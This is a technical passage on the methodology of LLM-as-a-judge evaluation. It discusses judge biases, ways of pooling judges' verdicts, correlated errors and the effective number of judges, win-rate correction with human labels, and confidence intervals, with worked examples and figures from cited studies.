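Comparing two fine-tuned versions of one model is more like judging the hard set. A researcher who tested only on easy pairs would prefer GPT-4o mini to Claude 3 Haiku, although Haiku was slightly more consistent on the hard ones. Choosing a judge by reputation can also mislead, since a 4B model in the table was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat on both sets.

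Judges' preference for formatting is worth testing separately. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and between 0.68 and 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models. Order bias, measured in the same way, never exceeded 0.04. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers prefer, but a model that had only learned to add headings would probably score better with most of these judges.

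The judges differed more on length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer one (0.44) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). A panel that includes both is less likely to reward padding than a panel of judges that all favour long answers.

### Fixing the set-up

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.518 without examples in the prompt and 0.627 with them. It rose to 0.725 when the prompt also told GPT-4 not to overthink. GPT-3.5 did much worse with the same advice, so giving every judge identical instructions may not be fair. It is better to adjust each judge's prompt on separate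 labelled pairs and then keep it fixed.

Soumik found similar differences with a set-up that combined explicit criteria, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 66.0% to 65.5%. With 400 pairs, differences smaller than about four or five points can't be detected reliably, so they are a weak reason to choose one set-up over another.

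Judging each pair of responses in both orders can reduce a judge's measured accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because a verdict that changed with the order became a tie, and ties counted as wrong. The effect on a win rate would be smaller, since a tie counts as half a point.

Researchers should also record the exact version of each judge. Soumik used names such as "gpt-4o", which the developer can redirect to a newer version, so nobody can be sure of repeating the test with the same model. Researchers also need a rule for unreadable output. In the *ROPOLL* experiments (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), the software recorded such output as a score of zero. For one small judge, this happened on 33% of the samples in one dataset. Marking these cases as missing and reporting their number keeps formatting failures from looking like harsh verdicts.

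Each tested model should answer the prompts once, and every judge should score the same saved answers. If the researchers generate new answers for each judge, some of the disagreement between judges will come from differences in the answers. This may have complicated the comparison when Saeidi and colleagues changed judges. Saving each judge's verdict on every prompt also lets readers combine the verdicts in other ways.

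### Separate scores or one pooled score

A pooled score is convenient for a leaderboard or a decision that needs a single number, but it can hide important disagreements between judges. For example, one component of RainbowPO had an average effect of almost zero because it raised one judge's scores and lowered the other's. A paper with three or four judges has room to report every judge's score as well as a pooled one.

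Raw scores from different judges aren't on the same scale. Self-training raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate by 4.1 points with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and by 6.1 points with Llama-3.1-70B. But the untrained model's score from Llama-3.3-70B (64.2%) is almost the same as the self-trained model's score from Llama-3.1-70B (64.5%), so comparing those two scores would hide nearly all of the gain. A judge's leniency raises both models' scores by about the same amount, so it cancels out when both scores come from the same judge.

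When researchers average the judges' score differences between models, a judge whose scores are spread twice as widely has twice the influence. They can correct for this by dividing each judge's scores by their standard deviation if they test many models. This isn't possible with only two, so it helps to report how many judges score each model higher, along with the average gap.

### Three judges, two models

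Suppose a researcher is comparing models A and B. Judge 1 is a relative of the model that supplied A's training feedback, and the other judges have no link to either model. The win rates are invented:

| Judge | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, related to A's feedback source | 76 | 64 | +12 |
| Judge 2 | 41 | 46 | −5 |
| Judge 3 | 55 | 56 | −1 |

Four ways of combining them give four pictures:

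| Rule | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.3 | 55.3 | A leads by 2 points |
| Median | 55 | 56 | B leads by 1 point |
| Majority of judges | 1 vote | 2 votes | B wins, by an unknown margin |
| Leave out the related judge | 48 | 51 | B leads by 3 points |

A leads on the mean only because of judge 1. The median and the majority vote limit that judge's influence even if the researcher doesn't know about the relation. Excluding judge 1 is best here, because the relation was a reason to do so before it gave any verdict. If judge 1 were unrelated to both models, its dissent might be correct, and the honest course would be to report all three judges' verdicts. On a benchmark of 805 prompts, leads this small could also be due to chance.

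A judge excluded because it is related to one model must be excluded for both. If the researcher leaves out judge 1 only when scoring model A, A's average is 48 and B's is still 55.3. B's lead grows from 3 points to 7.3 because only B's average still includes scores from the most lenient judge.

Comparing median scores can also mislead. If judge 3 scored both models ten points higher, it would give them 65 and 66. The medians would then be 65 for A and 64 for B, so A would lead even though no judge had changed its preference. Taking the median of the judges' score differences (A minus B) avoids this, because it is −1 in both cases.

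The panel could instead vote on each prompt, with the majority deciding which model wins. A win rate based on majority verdicts is not comparable with one from a single judge. If three judges each prefer a model on 60% of prompts, independently of one another, the majority prefers it on 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. If the judges always agree, the figure stays at 60%.

### The Panel of LLM Evaluators

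Verga and colleagues made the best-known early case for pooling judges' verdicts. Their Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) combined three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They tested it on factual questions, questions that take several steps of research, and Arena-Hard. For the first two, the judges voted on whether an answer was correct. For Arena-Hard, the researchers averaged the judges' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often produce no majority.

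On the factual questions, agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was as follows:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it never beat its own best member by more than 0.014, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better. GPT-4's weak result on Natural Questions was also due in large part to its prompt. The best member was Haiku on two datasets and Command R on the third, and the panel's main advantage is that nobody had to know this in advance.

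On Arena-Hard, the panel's ranking was closer to that of Chatbot Arena's human voters than GPT-4's or any single panel member's was. Its Kendall rank correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.778, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.730 for the best panel member. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the voters ranked it fourth.

Verga and colleagues also compared each judge's accuracy scores for the tested models with the scores people gave. On the harder version of HotpotQA, the standard deviation of the differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge with the largest spread. Pooling reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives its own model nine extra points, the average still rises by three.

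At April 2024 prices, the panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. The saving came from using small models, so it wouldn't apply to a panel of three leading models. Verga and colleagues tried only a few judges and left open how to choose the members.

### When one judge goes badly wrong

PoLL's average works well if the judges' errors are small and scattered around the right score. Acharya and colleagues examined what happens when a judge sometimes fails completely, for instance by giving everything top marks. They show that the error of the average is then

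$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,(\mu_i - y)$$

where N is the number of judges, αᵢ is the share of cases on which judge i fails, μᵢ is the average score it gives when it fails, and y is the correct score. Suppose one of three judges fails on 30% of cases and gives 0 where the correct score is 3. The bias is 1/3 × 0.3 × (−3) = −0.3. If the software misreads this judge's output as 3,000 in those cases, the bias is about 300. No limit on μ means no limit on the bias, and adding judges doesn't help in the worst case, because a larger faulty score can always make up for the larger N.

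Win rates range from 0 to 100, so one faulty judge in three can move their average by at most 33 points, and a simple check would catch any value outside that range. The proof therefore matters most where software extracts scores from free text.

The remedy, called RoPoLL, keeps the panel but replaces the mean with the geometric median. When judges score several qualities at once, each judge's scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

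$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - y_i \rVert$$

Suppose three judges score an answer at about 2.5 for both accuracy and clarity, while a fourth gives it 0 and 5. Each of the fourth judge's scores is possible on its own, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs, so the geometric median gives it less weight. For a single number such as a win rate, RoPoLL is the ordinary median.

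Acharya and colleagues compared the geometric median with the mean for combining judges' scores. They tested 13 open-weight judges, from 4B to 675B parameters, on scored answers from HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. They formed panels of three and replaced some of the scores with faulty ones. On HelpSteer 2, with 30% of scores moved at random to the top or bottom of the scale, one panel's typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median, about 19% lower than the roughly 1.45 with the mean. When the faulty scores were zeros or mirror images of the correct ones, the two methods' errors were much closer.

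Without added faults, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's, but usually only about 1% larger. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased. Real failures were much rarer than 30%. On HelpSteer 2, judges produced unreadable output only 0.6% of the time on average. For a panel that has passed the earlier checks, choosing between the mean and the geometric median will probably matter less than choosing the judges.

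Going from one judge to three reduced the error sharply, but a fourth added little. Judges' errors are correlated, which the next section covers.

With enough human ratings, researchers can also learn how much weight to give each judge. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten judges, each of which scored one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They simulated human preferences with a language model playing 14 characters. A small neural network trained on the judges' scores explained 57.8% of the variation in these preferences, compared with 49.8% for the plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge. The single judge's poor result isn't surprising, since each judge scored only one quality. When the judges' scores became too harsh or too generous, the average lost up to 40% of its predictive power,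 while the network lost less. Because the preferences were simulated, the learned weights may not suit real people.

### Letting the judges confer

Instead of pooling separate verdicts, some systems have judges discuss an answer before deciding. Feng and colleagues tested both approaches, again counting how often a verdict changed with the order of the answers:

| System | Easy set (%) | Hard set (%) |
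|---|---|---|
| Best member of a strong panel → panel | 7.2 → 6.7 | 25.0 → 24.5 |
| Best member of a weaker panel → panel | 13.3 → 11.6 | 41.5 → 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B alone → in debate | 12.9 → 33.4 | 38.6 → 65.1 |
| Qwen3-30B alone → in debate | 18.0 → 26.1 | 64.9 → 51.8 |

Pooled verdicts were slightly more consistent than those of the best single judge. Debate, in which copies of one model played different roles, made verdicts less consistent in three of the four tests. Feng and colleagues also tried fewer rounds, different roles and simultaneous speaking, but every version still did worse than no debate.

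In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at why discussion might do harm. In their debates, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the judge could then revise it. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one answer, claimed that most people preferred one of them, or told the models to reason first. Consistency fell in the first round for every pairing of judge and critic and mostly didn't recover. When DeepSeek-V3 debated with itself on MT-Bench questions, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5% in the first round and was 71.7% after three rounds.

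Some of this instability may have arisen because the instructions encouraged the critic to disagree. When the critic was modified to ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4o mini's consistency on MT-Bench rose from 79.3% alone to 83.1% after three rounds of debate. A debate can therefore make a judge better or worse depending on the critic, but evaluators rarely have an unbiased critic.

It is safer to have several judges give independent verdicts, which a "meta-judge" reads before deciding. With this arrangement, overall consistency was typically within 2% of a single judge's. Giving GPT-4o mini four verdicts to read raised its consistency under a change of order from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second dataset. None of these tests measured whether the verdicts were right, but they give no reason to prefer a debate to simple pooling.

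### Pulling judges towards the consensus

Another approach is to use the judges to correct one another. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judge one another's answers, and each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. A small neural network then adjusts how much each verdict counts. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which may signal self-preference. The network is trained to move each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten, so it needs no human labels.

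On 100 new prompts with human ratings, this reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with the human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the unadjusted average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who can run all ten would do better to average them. UDA looks more useful for improving a single judge after the network has been trained, though an already accurate judge may get slightly worse.

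The consensus may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their method could reinforce it. When they removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, with the spread between them shrinking by 66.2%, but the correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, lower than before any correction. Judges adjusted in this way also can't provide independent evidence, because the method has trained them to agree.

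### The case for a single judge

A single judge that has agreed well with human ratings is cheaper than a panel and may be just as accurate. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined set-up agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error.

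Adding weak judges to a strong one can also make the verdict less accurate. Suppose one judge is right 85% of the time and two others 65%, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 80.9% of the time. The weaker judges would each have to be right about 70% of the time for the panel to match the best judge alone. Real judges tend to make the same errors, which makes it even harder for a panel to beat its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine never meaningfully outperformed its best member. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped, even when the researchers set the weights using the correct answers. Feng and colleagues' weaker panel was less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

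Asking the same judge several times improves accuracy only slightly, so it is not a substitute for a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five.

Keeping the same judge also makes new scores comparable with old ones. A panel loses this comparability whenever a member changes, which is more likely with more members. A single judge doesn't guarantee comparability either, because it can be retired, as AlpacaEval's default judge was.

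However, researchers can identify the best member only by checking the judges against correct answers or human ratings. Without such data for a similar task, they may pick the wrong judge, and a panel limits the effect of that mistake. A judge that is accurate on average can also still be biased towards a particular model. For example, it could agree with people on 71% of ordinary pairs and still overrate a model trained on answers from a relative of the judge, and further scoring by the same judge would not reveal this bias.

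For research on fine-tuning, it makes sense to use both a single judge and a panel. One inexpensive, well-tested judge can guide the many small decisions made during development. Two or three capable judges from other families can then score the final models once. The development judge's score also belongs in the paper, but in a separate column, because the researchers have already used it to choose the model.

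## How much independent evidence a panel contains

Judges from unrelated families can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three judges each pick the worse answer on 20% of prompts. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of prompts and right on 51.2%, so a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1.5% of the time. If they always err on the same prompts, a unanimous verdict is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge's. A high rate of agreement doesn't show which case applies, because accurate judges also agree often.

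### The effective number of judges

Suppose n judges score the same answers. Each judge's error has variance σ², and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\,\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + (n-1)\,r\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the judges' separate variances, and the second from the correlations between them. With m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

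$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For nine judges with r = 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation add very little:

| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

As n grows, the number of independent judges a panel is worth approaches 1/r, because the 1 in the denominator stops mattering and n / (nr) remains. Reducing the correlation helps more than adding judges. At r = 0.2, nine judges would be worth about 3.5 independent judges, more than a panel of any size could reach at r = 0.391.

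The formula doesn't detect every shared bias. Suppose each judge wrongly favours model A on one prompt in ten, and these prompts vary independently between judges. The errors are uncorrelated, so the panel counts as fully independent, but every judge's win rate for A is ten points too high, and so is the average.

### Nine judges, 51 shared failures

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026. Its judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct. The nine judges came from seven developers, and each was wrong on 28% to 36% of items.

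All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority verdict was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates.

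Some of these items were hard. Of the 51, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so in some cases it is debatable whether that answer was wrong. But the simulation already allowed for difficulty, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on this dataset. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones.

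Using judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between them, which averaged 0.389 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same family. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leaving out judges from a tested model's family is still worthwhile because it reduces family bias, but it doesn't make the remaining judges independent of one another. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456.

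### Twenty-one configurations, 2.6 votes

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found a similar limit in a practical task. Their judges checked whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or did neither. They ran seven models with three prompts each, for a total of 21 judge configurations, on 12,726 products.

The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.34 between different models and 0.53 between different prompts for the same model, so rewording a prompt added little. By the formula, seven models with a correlation of 0.34 would already be equivalent to 2.3 independent votes, so the other 14 configurations added only about 0.3.

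Yet this panel was more accurate than any of its individual judges, at 95.0% against 92.1% for the best one. A panel with a low effective number can therefore still be useful. Whether it beats its best member also depends on how much better that member is than the rest.

The panel had an advantage in this test. Each product came with a label from the software that generated the data, and the researchers accepted that label without human review when the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did for 88.9% of products. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, all from cases where the panel was not unanimous. When an accepted label is wrong, the panel gets credit for a wrong answer and a judge that correctly dissented loses a point. This could account for part of the panel's three-point lead.

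### From known answers to open-ended preference

These tasks had known answers, but many AlpacaEval prompts don't. The test closest to AlpacaEval in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used answer pairs from RewardBench. The error correlation was 0.44, and the nine judges were worth 2.0 independent votes. Judges can therefore make correlated errors when comparing answers as well as when labelling sentences, although each pair in this test still had a right answer.

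When a question has no right answer, judges can disagree because they have different priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Two judges chose the same overall winner 74.0% of the time. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on the attributes in 85.9% of the comparisons analysed. In one example, 19 judges all found one workout plan more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they split 11 to 8 on which was better.

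If judges have different priorities, their departures from the average reader should be less correlated, which would raise the effective number of votes. A shared preference for long or heavily formatted answers would lower it. The figure of two to three votes is therefore a good reason for caution, but it may not apply to a panel on AlpacaEval.

The correlations above describe errors on single items, which differ from errors in a win rate. Over 805 prompts, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, but each judge's general tendency to favour one model remains. To estimate how many independent judges a panel contains when comparing win rates, researchers would need to know how strongly those tendencies correlate between judges across many pairs of models. Neither the nine-judge study nor *SynthAVE* measured this.

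### Finding errors that all the judges share

If all the judges share a bias, comparing them with each other can't reveal it, but careful human ratings can. People can also be swayed by appearance, though. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictors using only the surface form of answers matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. This may be because better answers look different, but people who vote quickly may also reward polish. Ratings from reviewers who have time to check facts are a better standard for testing the judges.

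A controlled test can expose some shared biases without human labels. In *Reels-RSI*, Lin (2026) used judge models to compare explainer videos made with old and revised instructions. The revised version won 11 of 12 votes on the first set of topics. Lin then found that three judge models each picked the video shown second 62% to 81% of the time, and that the voting scheme had put the revised version second more often. When the revised version was shown first, its lead was no longer statistically significant. Adding another judge with the same bias would have made the original result look stronger.

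Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, developed a test for deciding when a panel's agreement should not be trusted. They took true claims from a fact-checking dataset and made false copies by changing a number or a name. Three small judges then accepted or rejected each claim without a reference text. The test looks at the false claims that judges accept, and uses two measures. One is the correlation between the judges' misses. The other is the "false-consensus lift":

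$$L = \frac{\text{share of false claims that all three judges accept}}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3}$$

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the judges' separate rates of accepting false claims. If each judge accepts 40% of them, independent judges would all accept the same false claim 6.4% of the time. If they all do so 16% of the time, the lift is 2.5.

| Changed detail | Correlation of misses | All three accept (%) | Lift |
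|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.402 | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| Name | 0.368 | 3.1 | 18.1 |

(The last two columns cover only false claims that GPT-4o could detect.)

The changed names have the higher lift, but the judges unanimously accepted far fewer of them. Lift can be high just because independent judges would almost never have made the same mistake, so the actual rate of unanimous acceptance matters too.

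Zhou and Lin treat agreement as unsafe if the correlation exceeds 0.15, the lift exceeds 1.5 and a significance test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. The same judges then recheck every claim the majority accepted, using a trusted reference. On these two sets, the recheck removed all the false acceptances.

Many systems ask for a second check only when judges disagree. In the test with changed numbers, 20.1% of the false claims still passed under that policy because all three judges accepted them. Larger judges were no safer on a set of 190 false scientific claims. Three small judges unanimously accepted 10 of the claims, and three larger ones unanimously accepted 21.

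Zhou and Lin tested only short factual claims, and they don't guarantee that a panel that passes their check is safe. A similar check for fine-tuned models could use pairs of answers in which one has a planted flaw, such as padding or an invented fact. If the judges often prefer the flawed answer in the same pairs, their agreement is weak evidence about a model that may have learned the same flaw.

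### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Researchers can also use a small set of human labels to correct the win rate computed from a judge's verdicts. Suppose a benchmark has 800 prompts, and people label a random 200 of them. The judge picks the tested model on 60% of the unlabelled prompts. On the labelled prompts, the judge picks it 122 times (61%) and people pick it 104 times (52%). The judge's figure is nine points too high on the labelled prompts, so the simplest correction subtracts nine points from 60% and gives 51%.

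Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method, known as prediction-powered inference, with several others. A more general version is

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_U - p_L)$$

where h is the human win rate, p_U and p_L are the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled prompts, and λ sets how much weight the judge gets. With λ = 1, the result is the simple correction: 52 + (60 − 61) = 51. With λ = 0, only the human labels count. The best value lies in between and depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human ones.

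Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's two error rates instead:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here p is the judge's win rate, q₁ is the share of human-judged wins that the judge also labels wins, and q₀ is the share of human-judged losses that it also labels losses. If the judge matches people on 88 of the 104 wins and 62 of the 96 losses, q₁ is 0.846, q₀ is 0.646 and the corrected win rate is 50.0%.

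| Method | Win rate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, unlabelled prompts | 60.0 | 2.0 |
| Human labels alone | 52.0 | 3.5 |
| Simple subtraction (λ = 1) | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Best weight (λ ≈ 0.39) | 51.6 | 3.2 |
| Error rates | 50.0 | 7.4 |

The judge's own score has the smallest standard error, but that error doesn't include the judge's bias. Simple subtraction is less precise than using the human labels alone. Even with the best weight, the judge's 600 extra verdicts improve precision only about as much as 47 more human labels would. This judge agrees with people on 75% of prompts, and a more accurate one would help more.

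Results from real judges are similarly mixed. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data, and none was accurate enough for the researchers' correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

Chen, Lu and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes to test how often 90% confidence intervals contained the human win rate. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For some combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected intervals never contained the human win rate. Intervals from the best corrections contained it about 90% of the time. But each used only 40 to 50 human labels, so they were 27 to 30 points wide, which is far too wide to tell most fine-tuning methods apart.

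A correction based on very few labels can do more harm than good. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-labelled items before its software reports judge-based statistics. The Chatbot Arena results suggest that comparing two similar models takes hundreds of labelled items.

The labels should also come from the comparison that the researchers want to correct. Lee and colleagues' method still works if the tested model wins more often than the models in the labelled sample did, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. But a judge may favour a model trained on answers from a model related to the judge, and labels for other models wouldn't reveal this. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini recognised 74% of Claude's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 44% of its losses to Qwen3-235B, although each figure comes from only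 a few dozen labels.

Researchers can correct each judge on a panel separately. But if they use the same human labels for every judge, the corrected win rates will tend to agree partly because of the shared labels, so this agreement isn't new evidence.

### Uncertainty across prompts

A confidence interval for a panel has to account for the fact that all the judges score the same prompts. The usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with new prompts:

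1. Make a table with one row per prompt, containing every judge's verdict on both models.
2. Draw rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one. Some prompts will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Calculate each judge's gap between the models, and the panel's average gap. For length-controlled win rates, fit the length correction again.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

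Drawing whole rows keeps the verdicts on each prompt together. Treating three judges' verdicts on 805 prompts as 2,415 separate observations would make the interval too narrow. If each judge's win rate has a standard error of 1.8 points, averaging the three would reduce the error to 1.0 if their verdicts were independent, but only to 1.5 if the verdicts had a correlation of 0.6. Verdicts usually correlate more strongly than errors, because judges also agree when they are right.

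Whole rows also keep the two models' results on each prompt together, so the interval reflects any chance variation that cancels between them.

### These judges, or judges in general

The bootstrap above treats the judges as fixed, so it can support the claim that these three judges prefer model A, but not that judges in general do. For the wider claim, the sample size is three, no matter how many prompts the judges score.

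Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty. With one answer per prompt, their formula for the variance of a model's average score becomes

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{nP} + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

P is the number of prompts, n is the number of judges used, and N is the number of judges that the claim covers. V_prompt is the variation between prompts, V_judge is the variation between judges' average scores for the model, and V_noise is the remaining variation. If the claim covers only the judges used, N equals n and the last term is zero. If it covers a much larger group, the last term is close to V_judge / n, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it.

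Zhu and colleagues had five judges grade answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the variance in scores was 0.393 from questions, 0.427 from judges and 0.830 from noise. With three judges, the standard error of the average score on the ten-point scale is 0.09 if the claim is only about those judges, and 0.39 if it is about a large group of similar judges.

Much of that difference comes from how strict each judge is, which cancels when the same judges score two models. The size of the gap between models still varies between judges. The three additional judges in the SAO study put self-feedback's length-controlled lead over Llama feedback at 8.3, 5.9 and 16.1 points. The mean is 10.1, and the standard deviation is 5.3. If these were three random judges, the standard 95% interval for the average judge would be

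$$10.1 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{5.3}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 10.1 \pm 13.2$$

or about −3 to 23 points. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the familiar 1.96 because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. All three judges favoured self-feedback, but three judges would agree on a winner one time in four even if each chose at random.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because two of the three judges are Llama models and the three are not a random sample. It is also unclear whether "judges in general" means every current model or only capable models with no link to the training, and either group changes whenever developers release or retire a model. It is safer for a paper with three judges to name them, report each one's gap with an interval across prompts, and limit its claim to those judges.
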